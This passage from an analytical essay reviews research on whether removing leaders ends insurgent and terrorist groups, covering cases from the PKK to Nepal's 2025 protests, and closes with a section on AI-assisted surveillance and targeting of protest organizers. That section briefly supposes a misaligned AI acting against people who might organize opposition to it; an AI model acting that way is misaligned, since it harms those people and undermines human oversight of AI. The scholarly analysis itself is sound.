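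Part of the disagreement is about what "works" means. After losing its leader, a group might carry out fewer attacks, suffer defeat, stop existing or agree to a settlement, and any of these can happen without the others. Russia killed the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev in April 1996 and the war ended that August, but Russia agreed to withdraw its troops. In El Salvador, the FMLN guerrilla coalition stopped fighting because it signed a peace agreement.

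### Do groups end sooner without their leaders?

Jordan's 2009 article *When Heads Roll* compared terrorist groups that had lost leaders between 1945 and 2004 with groups that had not. According to The Dish's *Cutting The Head Off The Snake* (2011), 53 percent of the groups that lost leaders collapsed, compared with 70 percent of the others. Removing leaders looked more counterproductive the older the group was. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) reports Jordan's warning that surviving groups may become deadlier as younger, more radical leaders take over.

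A comparison like this can make decapitation look counterproductive even if it has no effect, because a group has to survive for a while before anyone can catch its leader. Suppose there are 100 groups, and losing a leader makes no difference to any of them. In the first year, 40 collapse before the government catches any leaders. The government then catches the leaders of 30 of the remaining 60. Half of those 30 groups later collapse, as do half of the 30 whose leaders stay free. In total, 15 of the 30 groups that lost a leader collapse (50 percent), compared with 55 of the 70 other groups (79 percent), including the 40 that collapsed in the first year.

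Survival models avoid this problem by comparing groups of the same age. For example, they estimate whether, among groups still active after five years, those that had lost a leader were more likely to end in the next year. Price (2012) used such models in *Targeting Top Terrorists* and concluded that decapitation makes terrorist groups significantly more likely to end. The study covers 207 groups in 65 countries that were active between 1970 and 2008. With a few exceptions, they had carried out at least four attacks, at least one of them fatal. A group counted as having ended if it went two years without a violent attack.

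Price estimated that groups that had lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end as those that had not. The figure depends on whether we assume the effect lasts one year, two years or the rest of the group's life. A group with a 2 percent chance of ending in a given year would have about a 7 to 13 percent chance after losing its leader. These estimates account for the group's size, ideology, allies and rivals, and for the wealth and political system of the state it fought.

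In the raw counts from Price's data, unlike Jordan's, groups that had lost a leader were more likely to have ended than groups that had not. By 2008, 93 of the 131 groups that had lost a leader had ended (71 percent), compared with 44 of the other 76 (58 percent). (The article's text gives the total number of endings as 131, six fewer than these counts imply.) The choice of groups may explain some of the difference between the two studies. By requiring four attacks, Price left out many groups that would have collapsed before a government could catch their leaders.

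But only 40 of the 131 groups ended within two years of losing a leader. A government that expects a group to fall apart within months of a successful raid will usually be wrong.

#### Why timing matters

Price also found that the effect gets weaker with time. In the model that allows for this, losing a leader multiplies the group's risk of ending by:

e^(2.17 − 0.073 × years)

Price's estimates imply that losing a leader multiplies a group's risk of ending by about 8.8 when the group is new, 4.2 after ten years and 2.0 after twenty. Although the last figure is still a doubling, Price concludes that decapitation may have no effect after about twenty years, presumably because the estimate is too uncertain by then to rule that out. Price therefore advises governments to target leaders early and to spend less on hunting them as a group approaches its twentieth year.

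The article describes the effect as declining with the group's age in some places, and with each year since the group lost its leader in others. The advice to act early depends on the first reading, because if the effect only faded after each loss, removing the leader of an old group could be as damaging as removing the leader of a new one.

#### Was it the loss of the leader?

A government that can find a group's leader can probably find many of its members too, so good police work might explain both the leader's arrest and the group's collapse. Controlling for national wealth only roughly corrects for this. Price's best evidence comes from leaders who died of illness or in accidents, since those deaths don't depend on how good the police are. Groups that lost leaders this way were 2.5 times as likely to end as groups that did not. But there were at most 16 such deaths, and a result this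 strong would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time even if they had no effect.

Groups whose leaders resigned or were expelled were also more likely to end, and Price could not statistically distinguish these effects from the effect of decapitation. This fits the idea that replacing a leader endangers a group whatever the reason. However, a leader may resign because the group is already failing.

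### Comparing hits with near misses

Governments choose when to go after a leader, just as they choose when to arrest protesters, so comparing groups that lost leaders with groups that didn't can be misleading. Johnston (2012), in *Does Decapitation Work*, avoided much of this problem by studying only serious attempts to capture or kill a leader, and comparing those that succeeded with those that failed.

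The method works only if luck decides whether an attempt succeeds. In 1916, agents working for the American general John Pershing poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who drank at least half of it and was only slightly ill. Russian agents hid explosives in a car that was supposed to take Dudayev to a conference, but the schedule changed and he rode in a different car. Johnston included only attempts that came close in this way. He excluded cases where the leader fled before the soldiers arrived, because the leader may have had a warning, which is a sign of a stronger organization.

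Johnston found 118 attempts to capture or kill top insurgent leaders in 90 campaigns between governments and guerrillas. Forty-six of the attempts succeeded. A campaign was 27 percentage points more likely to end in a year when an attempt succeeded than in a year when attempts only failed, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. These differences are very large, since in an average year a campaign had about a 9 percent chance of ending and the government had about a 5 percent chance of winning.

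If government victories rose by 32 points but endings of all kinds rose by only 27, other endings, such as peace agreements and rebel victories, must have fallen by about 5 points. That drop could well be due to chance, but the figures give no reason to think that removing leaders helped the two sides reach an agreement.

Johnston's comparison of successful and failed attempts cannot show by itself whether successes helped governments or failures hurt them. A botched raid that killed civilians, for example, might prolong a war and make successful raids look more effective than they were. To check this, Johnston compared years with successful attempts, and years with failed ones, to similar years with no attempts. Successes raised the chance of a government victory by about 29 percentage points. Failures lowered it by about 2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

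#### How much was luck?

The outcome of an attempt was not purely luck. Raids and sweeps removed the leader 64 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for bombs. An army that can reach a leader's camp to raid it may already be winning. Johnston accounted for the method used. The successes and failures also took place in countries with similar incomes and political systems, and at similar distances from the capital, though the successes tended to be in more populous countries. But none of these factors measures who was winning the war.

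*Assessing the Effectiveness of Leadership Decapitation in Counterinsurgency Campaigns* (Johnston 2010), an earlier draft of the article, lists all 46 leaders whom governments removed. They include Velupillai Prabhakaran of the Tamil Tigers, whom the Sri Lankan army killed in May 2009 as it overran the last of the group's territory. The group's defeat was at least as much a cause of his death as a result of it. A few cases like this among 46 could noticeably inflate the estimated effect of removing a leader on government victory, because the leader's death and the defeat fall in the same year.

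### Jordan's objections

Jordan reviewed both articles in *Article Review 15* (2012) and called them two of the most sophisticated works on the subject, but was not persuaded that decapitation generally works. Jordan argued that if a group ended ten years after losing its leader, something else may well have been responsible. This is a fair objection to reading Price's results as showing that the loss of a leader is enough to destroy a group, but it is weaker against the models that counted the effect for only one or two years, which also found a higher risk of the group ending.

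Jordan also objected to Price's claim that terrorist groups are unusually dependent on leaders because they are violent and secret, and because their members join for a cause instead of a salary. Jordan replied that some groups do pay their members, and that others keep records and divide up responsibilities like any bureaucracy. Few scholars apart from Price and Michael Freeman had tried to explain why losing a leader should matter. But Price's explanation treats all terrorist groups as fragile, so a government can't use it to predict which ones will survive.

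Jordan argued that Johnston's study of failed attempts was not enough, and that we also need to look at groups that never lost a leader. Johnston's comparison with years without attempts partly answers this. Jordan also objected that the data stopped in 2003 and so missed many removals that did not destroy the group. The draft's list includes five later removals, a small share of the killings and arrests that followed the September 11 attacks. Johnston studied only top leaders, whose loss probably does the most damage, while the United States was also targeting many people below them.

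Each comparison leaves a different doubt.

| Study | Who is compared | What the comparison deals with | What could still mislead us |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's 2009 article | Groups that lost leaders and groups that did not | Differences in the age, size and type of group | Some groups collapse before anyone can catch their leaders |
| Price | Groups of the same age, with and without a loss | How long each group had already survived | Capable governments may both catch leaders and destroy groups |
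| Johnston | Successful attempts and near misses | The government's decision to make an attempt | Governments that are already winning may succeed more often |

The three scholars also disagree about which groups are vulnerable. Jordan and Price found that decapitation does little to groups more than about twenty years old. Johnston found signs of a larger effect in older campaigns, perhaps because a long war wears down morale. Jordan pointed out that Johnston had put all campaigns older than ten years into one category, which could hide a decline in the effect after twenty years. Price estimated that religious groups were almost five times as likely as nationalist ones to end after losing a leader, while Jordan considers religious groups especially resilient. Price's data included only 53 religious groups, so his result could change with a few more cases.

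#### Jordan's larger study

In *Leadership Decapitation*, Jordan examined 1,276 cases and again found that groups that had lost leaders were no more likely to end than other groups. Larger, older, Islamist and separatist groups were the least likely to fall apart or become less active. The most active groups became more active after losing leaders. Jordan attributes this resilience to bureaucracy, popular support and an ideology that doesn't need a particular person to explain it.

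The new result may differ from Price's partly because Jordan counted more people as leaders. In *No Silver Bullets*, an introduction to a discussion of the book, Tankel puts the number of groups at 180, which works out at about seven cases per group. Price counted only top leaders, and his 204 captures and killings come to fewer than two for each group that lost one. Losing a regional commander should do less damage than losing the founder. If most of Jordan's cases involve lower-ranking leaders, an average effect near zero is compatible with a large effect from removing the top leader.

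### Attacks can increase while a group weakens

The evidence that capturing or killing leaders reduces attacks is much less consistent than the evidence that it helps governments win. The three estimates in Johnston's published article, converted to percentages, range from 24 percent more attacks after a successful attempt than after a failed one (a difference that could be due to chance) to 81 percent fewer. The larger reductions appear only after accounting for the region and the method used. In the 2010 draft, Johnston included a fourth estimate, close to zero, and wrote that better data would be needed to make a persuasive case.

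The data are poor. Both Jordan and Johnston counted attacks with the Global Terrorism Database, which relies on news reports. Jordan's figures include only five attacks by al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2006, the year an American air strike killed its leader, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi. Craig Whiteside, a former army officer who contributed to the discussion that Tankel introduced, had collected 1,104 statements that the movement released that year. More than 90 percent claimed at least one specific attack. Groups exaggerate, but hardly by a factor of 200. A count that misses nearly all of a group's attacks cannot show whether they increased after its leader died.

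#### Drone strikes in Pakistan

*The Wane of Command* (Rigterink 2020) uses the same basic idea as Johnston but looks at attacks month by month. It compares American drone strikes in Pakistan that killed a terrorist leader with strikes that missed. Groups carried out more attacks after a hit than after a miss. The difference was statistically significant in three of the following six months, when there were 48 to 70 percent more attacks.

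Losing a leader can lead a group to attack more, even if it makes the group less capable, because leaders also restrain their fighters. Too many attacks, or attacks on the wrong targets, can lose the group public support or provoke a response it can't survive, but fighters who want revenge or a reputation may not care. Suppose a leader commands ten cells that could each carry out three attacks a month, but allows only 15 of those 30 attacks. A drone then kills the leader, and the confusion cuts each cell's capacity by a fifth. With nobody to restrain them, the cells carry out 24 attacks a month, 60 percent more than before.

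After further tests of infighting, splits and the types of attacks that followed, Rigterink concludes that this loss of control explains the results better than other theories do. The tenants' organizer had the same supervision problem with volunteers who threw away their leaflets, except that here the government may suffer when supervision fails. *Were Drone Strikes Effective* (2022) notes that American officials have often cited al-Qaeda's reduced control over its organization as a benefit of the drone campaign. Rigterink's results suggest that reduced control can also do harm, at least to people living near the fighters.

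A near miss might also reduce attacks, for instance by sending the leader into hiding, and this could explain part of the gap between hits and misses. The study covers only one country and a period of months, and a group that splits into violent factions can still lose the war, so the study doesn't contradict Johnston's finding that governments are more likely to win.

#### Drug cartels in Mexico

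The Mexican government's campaign to capture or kill the leaders of drug cartels, which began in late 2006, provides a test outside politics. In *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (2015), Gabriela Calderón, Gustavo Robles and colleagues compared places where a leader was captured or killed with similar places where none had been. They looked at how violence changed from before to after, and also built comparison groups by combining places where earlier violence had followed a similar path.

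Killings increased after a leader was removed. Most of the increase in drug-related killings came within six months, while the increase in homicides among the rest of the population lasted longer. Removing lieutenants seemed to raise violence only in places on the transport network. This is consistent with rivals and would-be successors fighting over valuable routes the leader used to control.

The comparison between drug cartels and political groups is limited because drug profits remain after a leader is gone. Someone will always want the job, and new leaders can pay their recruits at once. A rebel group that can offer only a share of a future victory may have more trouble finding a successor. Still, the evidence from Mexico confirms that removing a leader can cause more deaths in the short run, even when the organization has no political cause and the leader does not become a martyr.

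### A jailed leader can still bargain

Most statistical studies treat capture and killing as two ways of achieving the same thing. Price found that both made a group more likely to end, but could not tell their effects apart. Johnston's results suggested that killing was more effective. According to The Wilson Quarterly, Jordan's 2009 article found that arresting second-tier leaders was more effective than killing them, perhaps because prisoners give information. None of these comparisons measures the effect on negotiations, where the choice between capture and killing may matter most.

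Erdoğdu (2025) argues in *Leadership decapitation in civil war* that an arrest creates a three-way negotiation among the prisoner, the state and the group. The state controls whether the prisoner lives, who can visit and whether release is possible. The prisoner may still be able to order a ceasefire, but neither the prisoner nor the state knows whether the fighters will obey someone in a cell, and the state has little reason to trust the prisoner.

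The prisoner can address both doubts by ordering something that the fighters will hate. An easy order would prove little, because the fighters might have done the same thing anyway. If they carry out a painful one, the state learns that the prisoner is still in charge and willing to give something up. This resembles Sander's account of leaders who prove their sincerity by accepting prison, though here the followers make much of the sacrifice.

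#### Abdullah Öcalan and the PKK

Erdoğdu developed this argument from the case of Abdullah Öcalan, founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which had fought the Turkish state since 1984. Nearly 30,000 people had died by the time Turkish agents seized Öcalan in Kenya on February 15, 1999. He appears on Johnston's list of successful removals, and scholars often cite his arrest as proof that decapitation works.

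The PKK first retaliated with attacks on soldiers and civilians, which Öcalan opposed. In May its remaining leaders declared their loyalty to him. At his trial he offered to serve the state he had fought for 15 years, and said that the fighters would leave the mountains if Turkey recognized the Kurds' cultural rights. The court sentenced him to death in June. In August he told the PKK to stop fighting and withdraw from Turkey, and its leaders announced that they would. He also ordered several senior members to give themselves up. Fifteen returned, and the authorities arrested all of them.

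The army attacked the fighters as they obeyed Öcalan's order to withdraw and killed close to 500, and thousands of members left the organization. One militant recalled that almost nobody thought the withdrawal was right but that nobody dared to challenge Öcalan. He had shown that he could control the PKK from prison, but the government still refused to negotiate, perhaps because it was already getting a withdrawal and a weaker enemy without giving anything in return.

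Öcalan then had a reason to put pressure on the state while the ceasefire held. In September 2002 he told the PKK to prepare for "legitimate defence", and by the following summer it had about 1,500 fighters in Turkey. Some of its leaders, including his brother Osman, wanted to give up the armed struggle, while others wanted to resume it. Erdoğdu finds that Öcalan backed the hardliners even though the other side was more popular. The PKK announced the end of the ceasefire on June 1, 2004, and Öcalan seems to have ordered it himself. A jailed leader can't wait as long as a free one, because the commanders outside grow more powerful each year.

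By the time the government began secret talks in 2006, it had to deal with both Öcalan and those commanders. The talks collapsed in 2011, and 2012 was the deadliest year since Öcalan's capture. A more public peace process began in 2013, when a crowd of hundreds of thousands heard his message calling on the PKK to disarm and leave Turkey. That process failed in the summer of 2015. Erdoğdu argues that having two sets of leaders made agreement harder, but acknowledges that the evidence can't show that this caused the failure.

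Erdoğdu concludes that Öcalan's arrest helped to end the conflict in the short run but was counterproductive later. An assessment that stopped in 2000 would show only the early success. Johnston's method records only whether a campaign ended in the year of the attempt, so it would miss a war that resumed five years later.

#### The call to disband

Later events also complicate Erdoğdu's verdict. In October 2024 Devlet Bahçeli, a far-right ally of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, proposed that Öcalan announce the end of the PKK in exchange for his release. In 1999, when Bahçeli's party was in government, its supporters had campaigned for Öcalan's execution. Officials decided against executing him, partly because of how his death might affect later politics.

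On February 27, 2025, after 26 years in prison, Öcalan called on the PKK to lay down its arms and dissolve. The group declared a ceasefire two days later and announced in May that it would disband. In July, 30 of its fighters burned their weapons at a ceremony in northern Iraq, and in October the PKK said it was withdrawing its remaining forces from Turkey.

Turkey could not have obtained such a call from Öcalan if it had hanged him. That supports Erdoğdu's claim that arrest and killing differ, but it also suggests that the arrest had better long-run effects than Erdoğdu judged. Other pressures may have mattered as much as Öcalan's authority, including Turkish military operations and the fall of Syria's government in December 2024. Because Erdoğdu built the theory from this case, a fair test would need other jailed leaders, including some whose followers stopped listening to them.

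### The killing of Hamas and Hezbollah leaders

People have made very different predictions about how Israel's killings of militant leaders since October 2023 will affect the chances of a settlement. In July 2024 Israel killed Ismail Haniyeh, the political leader of Hamas. In September it killed Hassan Nasrallah, who had led the Lebanese group Hezbollah since 1992. In October its soldiers killed Yahya Sinwar, Haniyeh's successor, who was widely seen as the main planner of the attack of October 7, 2023.

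Erdoğdu notes that analysts disagreed about the likely effects of Haniyeh's and Sinwar's deaths. Some thought that killing Haniyeh would make a hostage deal easier, because the Israeli government could claim victory. Others expected it to destroy trust and strengthen the hardliners, since many saw Haniyeh as relatively moderate. Hamas did replace him with Sinwar. After Sinwar's death, some analysts thought Hezbollah and its backer, Iran, would be more willing to make a deal, while others expected Hamas to become more determined.

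Hezbollah and Israel agreed to a ceasefire in November 2024, two months after Nasrallah's death. Hamas and Israel began one in January 2025, three months after Sinwar's death. Israel resumed its offensive in Gaza that March and agreed to another ceasefire with Hamas in October. None of these agreements settled the underlying conflict, and both groups continued under new leaders.

We can't tell how much the killings contributed to the ceasefires. In the weeks around Nasrallah's death, Israel also detonated thousands of pagers that Hezbollah members carried, bombed the group's weapons stores and invaded southern Lebanon. In Gaza, Israel had fought a devastating war for over a year before the ceasefire. Hezbollah might have accepted a ceasefire even if Nasrallah had survived.

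These cases also differ from most in Price's and Johnston's data because Israel killed so many leaders in a short time. It eliminated much of Hezbollah's senior command within a few months, including possible successors to Nasrallah. In the network example, removing the right pair of people together did more damage than removing the most important person and then the next. The same may be true of armed groups, but estimates based on the loss of one top leader don't measure how much more damage a government does by also removing the likely successors.

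## Why some movements outlast their leaders

A movement can survive the loss of its leader if someone or something else can do the leader's work. In the tenants' example, the ruler summarized this as a 0.4 chance of an adequate replacement. Freeman (2014), in *A Theory of Terrorist Leadership (and its Consequences for Leadership Targeting)*, offers a way to break that estimate down by asking what a terrorist leader does that nobody else in the group can do as well.

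Freeman argues that leaders may provide inspiration, operational direction, both or neither. They inspire people through charisma or an ideology, meaning an account of what is wrong, who is to blame, what should change, which methods are legitimate and how the struggle fits into history. Operational direction covers strategy, attack planning, recruitment, money and alliances.

As a group grows, both its inspirational and operational work tend to depend less on the leader. Recruits who never meet the founder get their inspiration from texts, videos and ceremonies, which remain when the founder is gone. Operational work can pass to deputies with separate responsibilities, as in Hezbollah, or to local cells that make their own decisions. This would help explain Price's finding that older groups survive the loss of a leader better. But some founders refuse to delegate, and a later leader can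 make a group dependent on one person again.

Suppose the tenants' campaign needs someone to run it and someone to inspire people. If the chance that somebody can take over running it is 0.8, and the chance that somebody can take over inspiring people is an independent 0.5, the chance of an adequate replacement is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. The ruler gains by arresting the organizer whenever this chance is below 0.6. Training a deputy who is certain to be able to run the campaign raises it only to 0.5, so the ruler still gains. But if the tenants already believe in their demands so firmly that nobody has to inspire them, the chance is 0.8 even without the deputy, and the ruler loses money by arresting the organizer.

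### Three groups that lost their leaders

Shoko Asahara both inspired and managed Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing twelve people. He claimed a unique power to save the world, charged followers $7,000 to drink a small glass of his blood, and chose the subway lines for the attack himself. After the police captured him that May, many members left. Those who stayed renounced violence and renamed the group Aleph.

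Abimael Guzmán, who founded the Shining Path guerrillas in Peru, had handed day-to-day operations to regional commanders by the time police captured him in September 1992. But the group's ideology was his, and his followers treated him almost as a god. When he called for peace from prison, more than 3,000 members surrendered. The group split, and Oscar Ramírez Durand, who led those still fighting, never inspired the same devotion.

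Freeman presents both cases as consistent with the theory, but each time the police removed far more than the founder. They imprisoned Aum's entire leadership. When they caught Guzmán, they also seized a computer with information on thousands of members, and within about three months they captured 12 of the 19 people on the central committee. We can't tell how well either group would have survived losing only its founder.

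The Armed Islamic Group (GIA) in Algeria had about eleven leaders in twelve years. Losing the first two had little effect, which Freeman attributes to the group being a loose collection of armed bands with a widely shared ideology. Two later leaders, Djamel Zitouni and Antar Zouabri, made the group more dependent on them by developing their own justifications for killing civilians. After Algerian forces killed Zouabri in 2002, the group disintegrated.

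The dates fit the theory less well than Freeman suggests. By the theory, the group should have been vulnerable when rivals killed Zitouni in July 1996, but it was near its greatest strength, and its massacres peaked the following year. Membership then fell from at least 5,000 to about 2,000 by 1999, while Zouabri was still in charge, as members who objected to the violence left for a rival group. The government later killed Zouabri, but his leadership may have harmed the GIA more than his death did.

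### What makes a leader easier to replace

**Written routines** can preserve founders' ideas without preserving their control. Osama bin Laden's call to attack the West spread through writings and videos, and people who had never met a member of al-Qaeda acted on it. Freeman therefore expected bin Laden's death in 2011 to have little effect. But even before his death, bin Laden was struggling to restrain al-Qaeda's affiliates, whose poorly planned operations killed thousands of Muslims. Written records can also help the police, as those on Guzmán's computer did.

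Trained deputies can help a movement outlast its leader only if they avoid capture. The Shining Path had experienced commanders, but the police caught many of them soon after they caught Guzmán. Jordan's view that bureaucracy makes groups resilient fits the idea that deputies help, but none of the studies isolates their effect.

The founder's personal standing makes succession harder. Aum and the Shining Path are the clearest examples. Öcalan's continuing authority over the PKK shows that a founder can overshadow possible successors even from prison.

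Secrecy could help or hurt a movement's chances of outlasting its leader, and Freeman's cases do not test which. It hides possible successors from the police, but it may leave followers unsure whom to trust when the leader disappears. A successor also needs the names of members and donors, and a careful organizer may not have shared them with anyone.

The evidence on **outside support** is mixed. In Belarus, it has helped Tsikhanouskaya keep leading the opposition from exile, but according to Ash, it earlier encouraged politicians to fight over each leadership vacancy.

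### Starting without a leader

A movement without a recognized leader doesn't have to replace one, but it still needs someone to act first. Margetts, John and colleagues note in *Leadership without Leaders* (2013) that about 95 percent of some 8,000 online petitions to the British government got fewer than 500 signatures. The number of people who signed on the first day was among the best predictors of a petition's success.

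One explanation relies on thresholds, where a person's threshold is the number of others who must join a protest before that person will. Suppose ten tenants have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first tenant starts protesting alone, which is enough for the second to join, and so on until all ten have joined. If the second tenant's threshold were 2 instead of 1, no one would join the first.

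Margetts and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment with 186 people to find out who goes first. In each round, they put people into new anonymous groups of seven to ten, gave each person 10 tokens and described a local cause. If the group contributed 60 percent of its tokens, everyone in it received an extra payment, including people who had given nothing. The analysis covers the rounds in which people could see how many others had already contributed.

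Just over half of the subjects went first at least once, but most of them did so in only one or two rounds. People who tended to join early or late were fairly consistent, while those in the middle varied more. Outgoing people and those who felt in control of their own lives tended to contribute earlier, while agreeable people tended to wait. People who generally put cooperation above their own gain were no more likely to go first.

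Groups whose members were more outgoing on average were more likely to reach the target. So were groups whose least outgoing member scored higher, but the researchers found no such link for the most outgoing member's score. This suggests that very reluctant people held groups back, but it doesn't show that one bold starter could make a group succeed.

Margetts and colleagues argue that a visible count of participants can replace much of a leader's coordinating work, because it shows people that others have joined. Rewards also matter less online because joining takes so little effort. Even a tenant with an expected gain of 0.01 would have reason to sign an online petition without payment if signing took less effort than that gain was worth.

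Nobody in the laboratory risked arrest, so the experiment is weak evidence of whether a count would be enough to get people to protest in the street. Margetts and colleagues also doubt that movements without an organization can easily produce lasting changes in policy.

### When too many people start

If people will join any group, however small, they may scatter among many small movements. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2026), in *Competitive Social Mobilization in Threshold Models of Collective Action*, simulate a population in which everyone starts alone. People take turns choosing at random among the groups large enough to meet their threshold, and can never leave the group they join. The share of people willing to join a group of a given size is:

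(size of the group / population)^γ

The exponent γ (gamma) measures how reluctant people are to join small groups. The table applies the paper's results to 64,000 people whose thresholds stay fixed.

| γ | Share willing to join a group of 640 | Largest movement at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 percent | 8 or 9 people |
| 0.5 | 10 percent | About 86 percent of the population |
| 0.7 | 4 percent | About 99 percent of the population |
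| 1 | 1 percent | About 100 people |

When people have no reluctance to join small groups (γ = 0), they join whichever group they happen to choose, and most groups end up with two to four members. When people are somewhat more reluctant, many wait for a large group, so whichever movement gets ahead can absorb them. But when γ reaches 1, too few people are willing to join small groups for any movement to grow large.

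A ruler who frightens away some of the people willing to go first could therefore accidentally unite a divided opposition. If people's thresholds instead change each time they consider joining, movements stay small until γ passes about 1.5, above which one movement takes over. A ruler is then better off making small groups easy to join, much as some African presidents encouraged their opponents to run separately.

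These results come from mathematics and simulations, with no data from real protests. The model also doesn't allow groups to merge, so it can't show whether an organizer could unite a scattered movement by negotiation.

### The Gen Z protests in Nepal

In September 2025, young protesters in Nepal with no recognized leader helped bring down the government in two days. *Gen Z Protests Across Asia Offer a Delicate but Renewed Democratic Order* (Khilji, 2026) describes their anger at corruption and at politicians' children displaying their wealth online. On September 4, the government blocked 26 social media platforms. The nonprofit Hami Nepal first called for a protest, according to Asia Democracy Chronicles, but many who came didn't know who had called it. In Global Issues' *Voting on Discord Was a Very Gen Z Way of Doing Politics* (2026), a participant recalls that members of one group thought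 they were at the center of the protest until they arrived and felt "like drops in the ocean".

Police in Nepal killed 19 protesters on September 8. Even more people came out the next day, and Prime Minister KP Sharma Oli resigned. Arresting one organizer would probably not have stopped crowds who didn't know who was leading them. But the government fell so quickly that the protests are weak evidence of whether a leaderless movement can survive months of arrests. The killings also gave people a reason to protest regardless of who led the movement.

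#### Discipline and bargaining

Protesters had little control over what others did in the movement's name. On September 9, crowds set fire to the parliament building and politicians' homes. In the BBC's *Nepal protests 'hijacked', Gen Z claim, as army patrols the streets*, groups that had led the protests blame "opportunists" for the destruction. One participant told The Wire that the lack of specific leadership had probably made agitators harder to control. This is plausible, though even a recognized leader might have struggled to restrain the crowds after the police killings.

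Nepal's army wanted to negotiate with the protesters but didn't know who represented them. Several groups claimed to, and The Annapurna Express reports that the army asked each to name one leader. Protesters also debated and voted on Discord, a chat app. They chose Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, as interim prime minister, and she took office within days. According to The Nation (2025), a Nepali nongovernmental organization ran the vote in a chat room with 160,000 members.

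Disputes over who represented the movement continued after Karki took office. *Competing Gen Z groups make negotiations hard* (Giri, 2025) describes an October meeting between Karki and 20 representatives. Protesters outside called the delegation "foreign agents" and complained that Sudan Gurung of Hami Nepal, widely seen as the movement's leader, had only handed out water during the protests. Gurung wrote that he and his colleagues had spent a month trying to unite the groups. With no agreed leader, many people could claim credit for the victory and a share of the influence it brought.

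#### Holding on to the gains

The movement had no organized demands before the protests. In December, some of its representatives signed a ten-point agreement with the interim government. The agreement promised commissions on constitutional reform and corruption, compensation and free medical treatment for the injured, and the release of people detained only for protesting (Giri, 2025, *Government, Gen Z leaders sign pending blueprint for reforms*). One activist tore up the agreement after the ceremony, and another leader disowned it that evening.

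An existing party turned the uprising into an election victory. In March 2026, the Rastriya Swatantra Party, founded in 2022, won nearly two-thirds of the seats in parliament, and Balendra Shah, a former rapper and mayor of Kathmandu, became prime minister. But The Kathmandu Post's *Gen Z uprising reshaped Nepal's politics* (2026) reports complaints from injured protesters and bereaved families that the government had not delivered the medical care and jobs they were promised. By July, young people were protesting against Shah's government too, according to Mirza's *Nepal's Renewed Gen-Z Reckoning* (2026).

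Recognized leaders don't guarantee a better result. Student leaders of Bangladesh's 2024 uprising founded a party, but Khilji notes that it won only six of the 30 seats it contested in February 2026. Several of these leaders had resigned over its alliance with a religious party. A former ruling party returned to power, although it gave cabinet posts to two prominent figures with roots in student politics.

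Rajbhandari, who interviewed 23 activists and five politicians in Nepal, argues that the movement succeeded partly because representative groups emerged to define its goals and negotiate, despite its leaderless ethos. The army was also willing to accommodate the protesters, which helped. If the army had sided with Oli, the people who came forward to negotiate would have been obvious targets for arrest.

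## AI systems and the targeting of organizers

A human ruler could use AI to find organizers, buy them off or frighten them. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could also act against people who might organize opposition to it. Some of the evidence on rulers comes from real governments, while the evidence on misaligned AI comes mostly from simulations. None of the works on AI discussed below uses the theory of political entrepreneurs, so applying it to AI is an inference.

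### Facial recognition and protest

In China, police purchases of facial recognition seem to have reduced protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tests whether weather that makes protest more likely led to fewer protests where the police already had more AI. It uses weather because the police can't control it. Simply comparing places with more and less of the technology would be misleading, because local police bought more of it after protests.

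Weather that favored protest had about a quarter less effect on the number of protests where the police's stock of AI was one standard deviation larger. If a season's weather would otherwise have caused eight extra protests, we would expect it to cause six. The weather's effect fell by at least half where the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, though cameras alone made no detectable difference.

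AI that other local agencies bought had no statistically significant effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect some governments being better at adopting technology. But unlike the weather, the purchases were not random, and police forces that bought more AI may also have become more repressive in other ways.

The study counts protests, demands and threats, so it cannot show whether the police caught organizers or scared off participants. Beraja and colleagues mention anecdotes of police using the technology to spot new faces at a protest and to follow suspicious people. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

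Language models can also help people build tools for monitoring protests. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) recounts that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts it linked to China. Their users had asked ChatGPT to debug a tool that searched social media for human rights demonstrations, so they could pass the results to Chinese authorities. The case does not show whether the tool ever helped anyone find an organizer.

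### Finding the organizer

A ruler looking for one organizer among 10,000 tenants gains more from reducing false accusations than from improving the chance of identifying the organizer. The informants in the earlier example had an 80 percent chance of naming the organizer and wrongly accused 1 percent of everyone else. Suppose AI has the same chance of naming the organizer but wrongly accuses fewer people.

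| Innocent tenants wrongly accused | People accused, on average | Chance that an accused person is the organizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 101 | 1 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 | 7 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.8 | 44 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 | 89 percent |

The ruler needed to be more than two-thirds sure before an arrest was worthwhile. Even a system with a hundredth of the informants' error rate would not provide that level of certainty by itself. But a much less accurate system could still help by shortening the list of suspects, because detectives can investigate 11 people far more easily than 101.

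Some governments may act before they are that sure. Hussain notes that China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which links identity cards to physical characteristics and looks for signs of unrest, has sometimes led officials to act on uncertain predictions.

Accuracy would also make threats more effective, because arresting the wrong people weakens the deterrent. If a ruler rarely made that mistake, the organizer would again face the full expected cost of 3,000 from the earlier example, which would be enough to deter them.

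AI could also help a ruler map who influences whom, and so identify a network's key player. Hussain points out that social network analysis is already part of state surveillance. A ruler with access to people's messages could use such analysis to find the little-known person who connects two groups.

### Tailoring offers and threats

A ruler who can predict how much each organizer would take to quit can avoid overpaying. Suppose half of all organizers would quit for 2,000, while the rest want 7,000 because they would lose loyal activists. A ruler who can't tell them apart must offer everyone 7,000 to be sure they all accept. A ruler who can tell them apart would pay an average of 4,500. Beraja and colleagues mention "targeted sticks and carrots" as one use of AI's predictions, though they did not study it.

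Surveillance would also help the ruler check whether an organizer had kept the bargain, which would make it safer for the ruler to pay in advance. It would give the organizer no similar way to hold the ruler to a promise of future payments.

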